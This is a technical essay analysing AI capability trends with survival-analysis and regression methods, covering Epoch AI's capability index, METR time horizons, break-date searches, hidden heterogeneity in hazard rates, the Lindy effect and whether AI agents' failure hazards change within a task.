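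The September 2026 table and the earlier edition, which ends in December 2025, differ on some release dates and on which models set records. Epoch AI originally dated Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April 2025 and later to 31 March. The earlier edition also had a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 with a score of 132.3, which kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet from being a record in June. The newer table lists the May version, at 127.2, separately from the September version, at 132.7, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes a record.

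Both editions contain 11 gaps between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but these corrections changed four of them:

| | Earlier edition | September 2026 table |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps that differ (days) | 11, 111, 113, 7 | 38, 84, 104, 16 |
| Coefficient of variation, all 11 gaps | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| p-value, Greenwood | about 0.15 | about 0.01 |

The test finds no significant regularity in the gaps in the earlier edition, but it rejects a constant rate when run on the newer edition's better data for the same period. The corrections also moved Gemini 3 Pro from 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 to 0.25 points behind it. Anyone who publishes a test on such data should therefore save the edition they used and rerun the test on later ones.

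### The ceiling on time horizons

METR's tasks limit the time horizons it can measure. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. As models improve, fewer of the tasks are hard enough, so the estimate depends on a few long ones.

This was already a problem in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons passed through the one-to-four-hour range that year, where METR's suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six of those lasting two to four hours. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic had been cautious about training its model for them. Since METR gives every model the same tasks, a few unrepresentative ones distort all models' results at about the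 same point in the trend.

In the comments below the post, a METR staff member, speaking personally, showed that curves other than METR's usual one also produce an exponential trend. A reader who estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve got wider intervals but a similar trend. The long-run growth therefore seems robust, but a test of whether the pace has changed relies much more on the last few models, whose estimates are the least precise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of about 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Another commenter judged from the model's success rates that it was one or two months ahead of the trend, whereas its estimated horizon put it 4.5 months ahead.

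By 2026, the best models had reached the limit of what METR's task suite could measure reliably. METR estimated that the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with that suite. It also described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. "At least 16 hours" is a censored measurement, so the analyst should use the probability that the horizon exceeds 16 hours, as with a censored spell. Entering it as exactly 16 would make progress appear to slow down, and leaving it out would remove the strongest model from the sample. The dates of new records don't help above 16 hours, because nobody can tell which of two models in that range is better.

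In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR has added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Longer tasks extend the range the suite can measure, but they also create a break in the data. If an analyst joins old values for early models to new values for recent ones, any difference between the suites will look like a change of pace at the date of the switch. To avoid this, METR or the analyst would have to run some of the same models on both suites, then fit the trend to values from one suite only. Human time may also relate differently to difficulty on the new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal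 multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI, and they recommend reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. METR's new post has an appendix of such diagnostics.

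## Whether the pace of capability gains has changed with regime age

People use "acceleration" to mean either that AI progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024 or that it keeps getting faster as the reasoning regime grows older. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, although the size and date of the change are uncertain. The public data on the second are compatible with anything from a moderate slowdown to a tripling of the pace.

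### The change in 2024

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the 10 non-reasoning models that set records in their series and another to the 13 reasoning models that did so. The lines rise by 6 and 14 points a year, respectively. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

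The difference between 6 and 14 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4's long lead. If the non-reasoning line starts at Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 instead, its slope is 10.8 points a year, and reasoning models would have raised the pace by about a third rather than more than doubling it. There is no good reason to drop GPT-4, but the comparison is fragile because it depends so much on one model.

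In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally, using four measures of capability:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Curves with more parameters nearly always fit past data better, so it compared the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and predicted the scores after that date. It then repeated the process, adding one observation at a time, until it had used all the data. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each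 cut-off.

On the first three measures, a single straight line predicted worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. The pair of separate lines predicted best across the three, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, the single straight line did best. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

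Support from three of the four measures is weaker than it sounds, because all three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics. Epoch AI also chose to separate reasoning from non-reasoning models after it was clear that reasoning models had pulled ahead, so the choice to fit two lines relied on hindsight, even though each prediction used only earlier scores. On any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well as the two lines. The study therefore makes a constant pace since 2023 unlikely, but it can't rule out a gradual increase that began before reasoning models existed.

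METR's time horizons have also grown faster in recent years. METR (2026) published the following doubling times in January, when it moved to a larger set of tasks.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

(The figure of 197 days combines new estimates with old ones for the three earliest models, which METR did not test again.)

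Changing the tasks affected the doubling time almost as much as changing the window. For models released since 2023, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by 34 days, and starting the window in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens it by another 42 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, both of which make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different underlying trend.

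Estimates for short windows also change a lot when new models arrive. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, METR's estimate for the two years together was shorter than either, even on the old tasks. By February 2026, Akimov's *AGI Progress Journal* had calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days for the latest six months. That is four doublings in six months, but the 95% interval for a single model in that period, Claude Opus 4.5, is about two doublings wide. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR also revised its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, which lowers the end of the series by a quarter of a doubling.

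### Searching for the date of the break

If reasoning models caused the change, the trend should change slope around September 2024. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated the date of the change from 17 record scores set between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after. The same method applied to METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

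As with Hansen's search for a break in the business-cycle data, a break found by searching over dates needs stronger evidence than one tested at a date fixed in advance, because the search picks the date where random errors happen to bend the series most. Suppose the true trend is straight, the scores are evenly spaced and the analyst tries every date in the middle 80% of the window. If the analyst then tests the best date at the 5% level as though it had been fixed in advance, the test can give a false alarm up to about 23% of the time, according to an upper bound derived by the statistician Robert Davies. To bring the rate back to 5%, the cut-off has to rise from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.6.

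Epoch AI compared the models by AIC and BIC, two measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. The model with a break scored better on both, by 5.2 points on AIC and 3.4 on BIC. These figures imply that the break reduced the squared error by about 42%. If the break date, 8 April 2024, had been chosen in advance, the p-value would be about 0.007. Adjusting for the search over possible dates raises it to roughly 0.04. AIC and BIC do not adjust for this search, because they count the break date as one ordinary parameter.

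Epoch AI also resampled its data 2,000 times. A trend with a break scored better than a straight trend in 90% of the resamples by AIC and in about 80% by BIC, so the result does not depend on one or two AI models. But every resample comes from data that already contain the bend, so this test doesn't measure how often a straight trend would produce such a bend by chance.

The date is much less certain than the break itself. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Another resampling exercise repeatedly dropped some of the models from METR's series, and 90% of the estimated dates fell between the start of 2023 and May 2024. That range excludes the October date that Epoch AI found for the same measure.

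Reasoning models could explain a break in April 2024 even though the first of them came out five months later, because Epoch AI's method requires the lines before and after the break to meet. If the true change was a sudden jump in level together with a steeper slope, a fit with that requirement can only approximate the jump by placing the break too early. Epoch AI's separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-mini. A continuous fit would therefore tend to put the break between February and September, and April is within that range.

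A regime's start date matters for testing duration dependence because regime age is counted from it. If an analyst sets the start date where the trend in the data bends and then tests for an effect of age, the same bend both sets the date and influences the test. Setting the date by an outside event, such as the release of o1-mini and o1-preview, is safer.

### Has the pace changed since September 2024?

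Once the regime's start date is fixed, the squared-age regression can test whether the pace has changed within the regime. The data are the 13 reasoning records from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A straight line through them has a slope of 14.2 points a year, with a standard error of 0.6. The scores scatter around the line by only about 1.2 points.

Adding the square of regime age gives a coefficient $c$ of 1.31 points per year squared, with a standard error of 1.24. Their ratio is 1.05, and with 10 degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.32. The window is 1.74 years long, so the estimated change in pace from start to end is

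$$2cT = 2 \times 1.31 \times 1.74 \approx 4.5$$

points a year, from 11.8 to 16.4. The 95% interval runs from −5.1 to +14.2.

The test has an 80% chance of detecting a change in pace only if the true change is at least about 13 points a year, which would mean a rise from roughly 8 points a year to 21 within 21 months. It would miss a doubling from 9 to 18 points a year more often than not.

The estimate also depends heavily on the first and last records. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra added two more records at the start of September 2026. Including or excluding them and o1-mini gives four versions of the test:

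| Records | Number | Change in pace over the window (points a year) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | 13 | +4.5 | −5.1 to +14.2 | 0.32 |
| o1 to Claude Fable 5 | 12 | +12.2 | +2.8 to +21.5 | 0.02 |
| o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra | 15 | +1.9 | −5.6 to +9.5 | 0.58 |
| o1 to GPT-6 Astra | 14 | +6.0 | −2.4 to +14.4 | 0.15 |

A series that starts with o1 and ends in June 2026 shows a significant acceleration, from under 8 points a year to almost 20, but adding the two records from September makes the result insignificant again. There is an argument for starting with o1, because o1-mini was a small model and o1 was the first full-sized reasoning model after the preview. But starting there leaves out the rapid early gain from o1-mini to o1, which was 6 points in only 96 days.

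Those two records also provide a small test of the straight line. Extended to 3 September, Epoch AI's trend predicted a score of 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's score of 166 was less than a point above that, and Fable 5.1's score was about a point below the prediction for its date. A modest acceleration would also have produced scores inside that interval.

#### Why these intervals are too narrow

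The regression assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for a series made up only of records. Using every model in Epoch AI's table would not help, because most are small or cheap and reveal little about the frontier. The Durbin-Watson statistic, a common test for dependence, is close to 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated. For the 13 records it is 1.9, which shows no clear sign of dependence, but with so few errors the test could easily miss a correlation of 0.3. A correlation of that size would increase the standard error by up to 36% and raise the smallest change detectable with 80% power from 13 points a year to as much as 18.

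The check cannot detect errors that recent models share. Epoch AI's 90% interval puts Claude Fable 5 between 9.3 and 15.8 points above GPT-5, so the average pace between the two models could have been anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year. The records scatter around the line much less than that interval would suggest, so much of the uncertainty is probably shared by the newest models. If the index exaggerates gaps between scores above 150, it does so for every record since August 2025. The trend would then bend upwards in the middle of the window without leaving unusual errors around the fitted curve.

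#### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic is evidence that progress sped up within the reasoning regime. Infobae reports that, on Anthropic's index of benchmark results, the company has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but METR judges that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. According to thezvi, an earlier estimate in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7, and adding more recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

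Epoch AI's public scores show a similar pattern for Anthropic, but a much weaker one for the frontier as a whole. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gained 12.9 points a year. From then until Fable 5 in June 2026, it gained 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as much. Some of that acceleration was catching up, because Anthropic was about 3 points behind OpenAI in September 2025 and had taken the lead by June. The frontier rose by 14.8 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by 17.3 points a year from then until Astra, only 1.2 times as much.

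The size of Anthropic's acceleration also depends on the end date. If the later period ends with Fable 5.1 on 1 September instead of Fable 5 in June, its pace falls to 18.5 points a year and the ratio falls to 1.4. METR's higher ratio could still be right, because it includes unreleased models.

An increase in October 2025 would also be hard to attribute to regime age. The baseline period began six months before the first reasoning models, so it covers parts of two regimes. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Other conditions that changed over the same months, such as Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, could have caused the increase instead.

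### Growth curves that fit equally well

An analyst can fit several complete growth curves and compare them, rather than test whether one coefficient is zero. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does this with METR's results on individual tasks. METR's usual method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but the reanalysis gives each task its own difficulty, which varies randomly around a value that depends on the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task. It estimates these difficulties together with every AI model's ability, and lets ability grow over time along one of four curves.

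A straight line in ability means that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, in this case every 4.3 months. The quadratic curve makes each doubling faster than the last, and the power law allows doublings to speed up or slow down. The fourth curve levels off at a ceiling. All four fitted METR's results about equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts:

| Growth in ability | Average forecast for a one-month horizon | Average forecast for a 125-year horizon |
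|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never reached | almost never reached |

Even among the curves that reach a 125-year horizon, the forecasts of when differ by two and a half years. The intervals around these forecasts are too narrow because the method treats the human times as exactly known. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but the data hardly changed the prior distribution for that date, so they contained almost no information about it.

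Within the range of the data, a curve with a slowly changing pace looks much like a straight line, and the two differ greatly only beyond it. The test on the 13 ECI records has the same weakness. A forecast based on the quadratic curve therefore relies mainly on the forecaster's reasons for expecting acceleration, even if the curve fits the existing points well.

A member of METR's staff replied that older models, back to GPT-2 in 2019, would probably rule out some of these curves. When the author added all the available models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but none of the smooth curves captured a visible bend around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The longer series supports a change around 2024 but doesn't show whether the pace has changed since.

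#### The forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the data supported a plateau just as well as a constant pace or an acceleration. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that it was steepest on 6 June 2025, so growth was already slowing.

An S-curve of this kind is steepest at half its final height, so METR's best estimates of 90 to 110 minutes around June 2025 imply a ceiling of roughly three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had a horizon of about 4.8 hours on the same tasks when it came out in November 2025, though the lower end of its interval was under two hours. The simple S-curve has clearly failed, because Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16.

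The curve fit closely largely because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. They minimised squared errors, so a 10% error on a model with a two-hour horizon counted thousands of times as much as a 10% error on a model with a one-minute horizon. The curve's typical error was 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable.

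Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies the basic ability of language models by the contribution of reasoning, with each following its own S-curve. Progress can then look exponential for years because a new technology speeds up as an older one levels off. In this model, a regime's pace does depend on its age. It rises at first, then falls as improvements to the method run out, and only another breakthrough restores it. The fitted curve for reasoning was projected to be steepest in June 2026.

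This second model's forecasts stayed close to METR's original exponential until July 2026, so earlier data could not show which was right. Horizons grew faster than either forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. With a doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would have been about 3.4 hours a year later, but Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. This counts against the fitted version of the second model, but horizons could still plateau later and at a higher level. According to Newsroom America, METR's updated plot in November 2026 still showed exponential growth on tasks that a program can check.

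### The answer depends on the unit

Whether progress accelerates depends on which differences in capability count as equal. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 121 minutes for o3 (April 2025), and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). In minutes added per month, the horizon grew about six times faster from o3 to Opus 4.5 than from GPT-4 to o3, but it doubled about every five months in both periods.

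| | GPT-4 to o3 | o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in minutes per year | 56 | 327 |
| Doublings per year | 2.4 | 2.3 |

In minutes, the pace between these models rose almost sixfold. In doublings, it fell slightly.

The ECI has the same problem in a less obvious form. Its intervals depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to every benchmark. A different curve might hardly change the ranking of the models, but it would change the distances between them. In the test on 13 records, the estimated pace rose from 11.8 to 16.4 points a year. That increase would disappear if a point near the top of the index represented 28% less real improvement than a point near the bottom. Nobody has an independent measure of capability precise enough to rule this out.

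This objection weakens claims about gradual ageing more than claims about a sudden change. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn steady growth into acceleration, or the reverse, but it can't put a sharp corner in a straight line. The scale could create a corner only by changing abruptly, which could have happened in 2024 if new reasoning benchmarks separated strong models from weak ones more sharply than older benchmarks did. The ECI and the time horizon would then both bend at about the same time, and their agreement would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

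The dates on which models set new records avoid the problem, because they depend only on which model scored higher. Tests on those dates found no significant trend within the reasoning regime, though the tests had little statistical power and companies' release decisions affect the dates. Another option is to report the squared-age test on several plausible scales and claim an acceleration only if it appears on all of them.

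The measured pace of progress also depends on the choice of tasks, separately from the choice of unit. METR's November tests included designing new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A measure based on such tasks would so far show almost no progress on any scale. Naam points to OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the length of task that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Four months of data from one company are not enough to show whether progress on real work has slowed with the regime's age or was always slower than progress on benchmarks.

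## Hidden differences that make a constant hazard appear to fall

AI products that have been on sale for a year without an incident can be less likely to have a first one than new products, even if no product becomes safer. Some products are riskier than others, and the riskier ones tend to have their first incident early, so the products still without an incident after a year are mostly the safe ones. Hidden differences between cases, which statisticians call unobserved heterogeneity, can therefore look like an effect of age, such as developers learning from experience and making their products safer.

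### How a mixture produces a falling hazard

Suppose 200 products go on sale. Half have a constant hazard of 0.5 a month, and the other half a constant hazard of 0.1 a month.

| Months on sale | Riskier products with no incident so far | Safer products with no incident so far | Combined hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 61 | 90 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 37 | 82 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 8 | 61 | 0.15 |
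| 10 | 1 | 37 | 0.11 |

The combined hazard halves in five months, purely because the riskier products drop out faster.

The same happens with any mixture of constant hazards. Let $\lambda$ be a product's hazard and let $E$ denote the average over all products at launch. A product with hazard $\lambda$ has no incident before age $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the combined hazard is

$$h(t) = \frac{E[\lambda e^{-\lambda t}]}{E[e^{-\lambda t}]},$$

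which is the average hazard among the survivors. Its slope is

$$h'(t) = -\left(\frac{E[\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda t}]}{E[e^{-\lambda t}]} - h(t)^2\right) = -\text{Var}(\lambda \mid T > t),$$

where $T$ is the age at the first incident. The bracket contains the survivors' average squared hazard minus the square of their average hazard, which is the variance. A variance is never negative, so the combined hazard can't rise, and it falls for as long as the survivors differ from one another. In the example, every product's hazard is 0.2 away from the average at launch. The variance is therefore 0.04, and the combined hazard begins to fall at 0.04 a month per month. After five months the variance is only 0.017, because most of the survivors are safer products.

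Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, found this pattern in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet aircraft. The pooled failure times suggested a falling failure rate, but each aircraft's failures were consistent with a constant rate. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. Individual prisoners may be reforming, or the prisoners may be a mix of two groups, one with a high constant hazard and the other with a low constant hazard.

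#### Hidden differences can also conceal ageing

If the individual hazards change with age, the slope of the combined hazard equals the average slope of the survivors' hazards minus the variance of those hazards. The combined hazard can therefore stay level or fall while every individual hazard rises.

Suppose that every product in the table becomes more dangerous with age. After five months, a riskier product's hazard has risen from 0.50 to 0.65 and a safer one's from 0.10 to 0.25. If the hazards rise by the right amount each month, the combined hazard stays at exactly 0.30. A test for duration dependence would then find none, however many products the analyst observed.

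Ridder and Verbakel, in *On the estimation of the proportional hazards model*, find that ignoring hidden differences always makes an estimated hazard rise too slowly or fall too fast. Hidden differences alone therefore can't explain why American expansions before the Second World War became more likely to end as they aged. But they may explain why Castro's estimate of $k$ rose when the model allowed each country its own average hazard. Mixing GPT-4's 352-day lead with the later gaps between records similarly makes those gaps look less regular than they are.

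Small samples usually won't reveal the mixture. A Weibull fit to a very large number of completed spells from the two groups would give a $k$ of about 0.78. An analyst would need roughly 75 completed spells, by the large-sample formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting this departure from a constant hazard.

### Separating a mixture from true ageing

A second set of products could all have the same hazard, which falls from 0.30 at launch to 0.15 after five months because their developers repair faults. If this hazard follows the same path as the combined hazard in the table, the two sets will produce identical data on first incidents. Data on more products would show the shape of the curve more precisely, but not whether repairs or hidden differences between products caused the fall.

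Economists studied this problem mainly with data on unemployment, in what they call the mixed proportional hazard model:

$$\text{hazard} = v \times \phi(x) \times \psi(t).$$

Here $v$ is the hidden part of a person's or product's risk, $\phi(x)$ is the effect of measured characteristics $x$ (covariates), and $\psi(t)$ is the true effect of elapsed time. Lancaster and Nickell argued in 1980 that data could not separate $v$ from $\psi(t)$. Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, showed that the data can separate the two if the model includes covariates.

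Covariates help because a change with age in the ratio between two groups' hazards is evidence of hidden differences within the groups. Suppose that some products can act without asking a user for permission, and that this doubles their hazard. Without hidden differences, their hazard is twice that of the other products at every age. Now suppose that each group is an equal mixture of two types, with monthly hazards of 0.5 and 0.1 for the products that ask permission and 1.0 and 0.2 for those that don't. At launch the average hazards are 0.30 and 0.60, a ratio of 2. But the group that doesn't ask permission loses its riskier products sooner, so after five months the ratio is only 1.45.

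The argument holds only if acting without permission doubles the hazard at every age. If the extra danger shrank as users got used to the product, the ratio would fall even without hidden differences. The covariate must also be unrelated to the hidden part of the risk. It would not be if careful developers were less likely to let their products act alone.

*The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model* (Heckman and Singer, 1984) gives further conditions under which hidden differences can be separated from a real change in the hazard over time, including some for models without covariates. Without covariates, though, the analyst has to assume a formula for the hazard, and the answer can depend heavily on that formula.

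Even when separation is possible in principle, the estimates may be poor. In *The Singularity of the Information Matrix of the Mixed Proportional Hazard Model*, Ridder and Woutersen (2003) obtain estimates that improve at the usual rate (four times as much data halves the error), but they require, among other conditions, that $\psi(t)$ stay away from zero and infinity near the start of a spell. A Weibull hazard starts at zero if $k$ is above 1 and at infinity if $k$ is below 1, so it meets this condition only when $k = 1$.

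#### Two spells from the same case

Repeated spells are more useful because they allow comparisons within a single case. Suppose a product has two completed spells between incidents, with the same constant hazard in both. The longer spell has a 50% chance of being more than three times as long as the shorter one, whether the hazard is high or low. If the hazard rises within each spell with $k = 2$, the chance is 20%, and if it falls with $k = 0.5$, it is 73%. An analyst with many such pairs could count how often the longer spell is more than three times as long, without knowing how products differ.

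Honoré proved in 1993 that repeated spells can separate hidden differences from true ageing under weaker assumptions than single spells require (explained in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Repeated spells can also show that the mixed proportional hazard model is wrong. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) rejected it using pairs of spells from labour-market and price-change data.

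The main difficulty with AI products is that developers usually change a product after an incident. The second spell then belongs, in effect, to a different product, so comparing the two spells would mix the effect of the repair with the effect of elapsed time. Regimes are even harder to study this way, because each one happens only once.

### Why an old regime can seem durable

Uncertainty about a single case can also make a constant hazard appear to fall. Suppose an analyst in September 2024 thought that the new reasoning-model regime had a constant hazard of ending, equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.3 per year, and so estimated it at the average, 0.9. By 1 September 2026, the regime had lasted 1.97 years, which would have been unlikely at the higher hazard. The probability of the higher hazard therefore fell from 50% to about 9%, and the analyst's estimate fell to 0.40 per year.

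The calculation is the same as for a mixture of products, but there is only one regime. If its hazard was 1.5 per year at the start, it is still 1.5, and only the analyst's information about it has changed.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why old things often seem likely to last longer than new ones. The Lindy effect is the tendency for expected remaining life to increase with age, as it might for a book that has been in print for centuries. Ord distinguishes an empirical version, which appears in the observed lifespans of a population, from an epistemic version, which appears only in someone's estimates. Researchers can test the empirical version by collecting lifespans, but too few AI regimes have ended to do that. Only the epistemic version is available for AI regimes, and it depends on whether the prior is reasonable.

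Ord starts from a constant hazard that could lie anywhere between zero and some maximum $K$, with every value equally likely. The probability of surviving to age $t$, averaged over those values, is

$$S(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-Kt}}{Kt}.$$

Once $Kt$ is large, the probability of survival is close to $1/(Kt)$ and the estimated hazard is close to $1/t$. Doubling the age then halves the probability of survival, so the median remaining life equals the age already reached. On 1 September 2026, this gives the reasoning regime a 50% chance of lasting until August 2028.

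This estimate does not require the regime to become more robust. Ord shows that the effect persists even if the hazard rises as a power of age, as long as its overall level is uncertain in the same way. If the hazard were proportional to age, for instance, the median remaining life would still grow as the regime got older. It would be about 41% of the current age, or 298 days for the reasoning regime. The effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life, and it eventually fades if the analyst is certain that the hazard exceeds some minimum.

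Ord also derives the same median using an argument from the physicist Richard Gott, which assumes that the present is a random moment in the regime's life. On that assumption, the regime has a 50% chance of being less than halfway through, and a 95% chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. For the reasoning regime, that range is 18 days to 77 years, which is too wide to be of much use. The assumption is also doubtful if people ask how long a regime will last mainly when they already suspect that it is ending.

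If the reasoning regime's hazard is constant, its actual chance of ending is the same now as it was a year ago, but a reasonable observer who doesn't know the hazard should give a lower estimate now than they would have then.

### Do AI agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on?

AI agents attempting tasks provide far more data than regimes do. But their hazard is measured over task length, meaning the time a skilled person needs to do the task, rather than over calendar time. A falling hazard within tasks would therefore not show that AI progress or incident rates change as a regime ages.

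Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The chance would be constant if a task were a long chain of steps and any failed step ruined the attempt. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

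Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull hazard to the same kind of data and found $k$ below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he puts the typical $k$ for AI at about 0.6 and concludes that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

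The value of $k$ matters most for very short and very long tasks. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour:

| | Constant hazard ($k = 1$) | Falling hazard ($k = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 6-minute task | 93% | 84% |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

We can't even tell from the data which type of curve is right. Hamilton found that METR's usual curve fitted about as well as the Weibull, but Ord notes that METR's curve predicts 99% horizons about 20 times as long as the Weibull does.

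#### Varied tasks produce the same curve

METR measures an agent's success on short tasks and on different, longer tasks. If some tasks are harder than others per minute of human work, the overall success curve combines tasks with different hazards, and the hazard will appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to the half-life paper.

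Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with $k$ below 1 can come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. In one simulation where every task had a constant hazard, fitting a single Weibull curve gave a $k$ of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that convinced Ord. If differences in difficulty multiply the hazard and are unrelated to task length, an overall $k$ of 0.6 shows only that the $k$ within tasks is at least 0.6, so it could be 1 or 2. The human figure may be low for the same reason, and also because the people who attempted the tasks differed in ability.

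Repeated runs of the same task can help, as repeated spells do. If a task has a constant hazard $\lambda$ and length $t$, two independent runs both succeed with probability $e^{-\lambda t} \times e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-2\lambda t}$. This is also the probability that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard. It holds for every $\lambda$, so it also holds for the average over a mixture. More generally, if $S(t)$ is the average success rate on tasks of length $t$,

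$$\text{Pr(both runs succeed)} = S(2^{1/k}\,t),$$

where $k$ describes the hazard within tasks. With a constant hazard, two runs should both succeed on one-hour tasks as often as a single run succeeds on two-hour tasks. If the hazard falls within tasks, the matching length is more than two hours, and if it rises, less.

Zhao applied this to METR's public data. In the older of two releases, the matching length for the five leading models was 1.2 to 1.35 times the original length, and each model's 95% interval excluded 2. These ratios correspond to values of $k$ between 2.3 and 4.1, which suggests that the hazard rises within tasks. The estimates compare only runs from different batches, because runs launched together may share a technical fault and fail together, which would make the hazard seem to rise.

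The newer release gives weaker evidence. Only five of its ten leading models had enough runs in different batches, and the intervals for three of those five excluded a constant hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard. The main analyses found no model in either release whose whole interval indicated a falling hazard.

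This is fairly good evidence against treating Hamilton's $k$ as a measure of how an agent's hazard changes while it works, but the case for a rising hazard is much weaker. Zhao's paper is a recent preprint by a single author, who checked the results but left much of the mathematics and code to AI assistants. The method assumes that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty per unit of human time. That is doubtful for METR's tasks, because Nguyen and Fithian found an uneven relation between human time and AI difficulty. Zhao points out that a $k$ above 1 could also mean that longer tasks are disproportionately hard for AI, while the hazard stays constant within each task.

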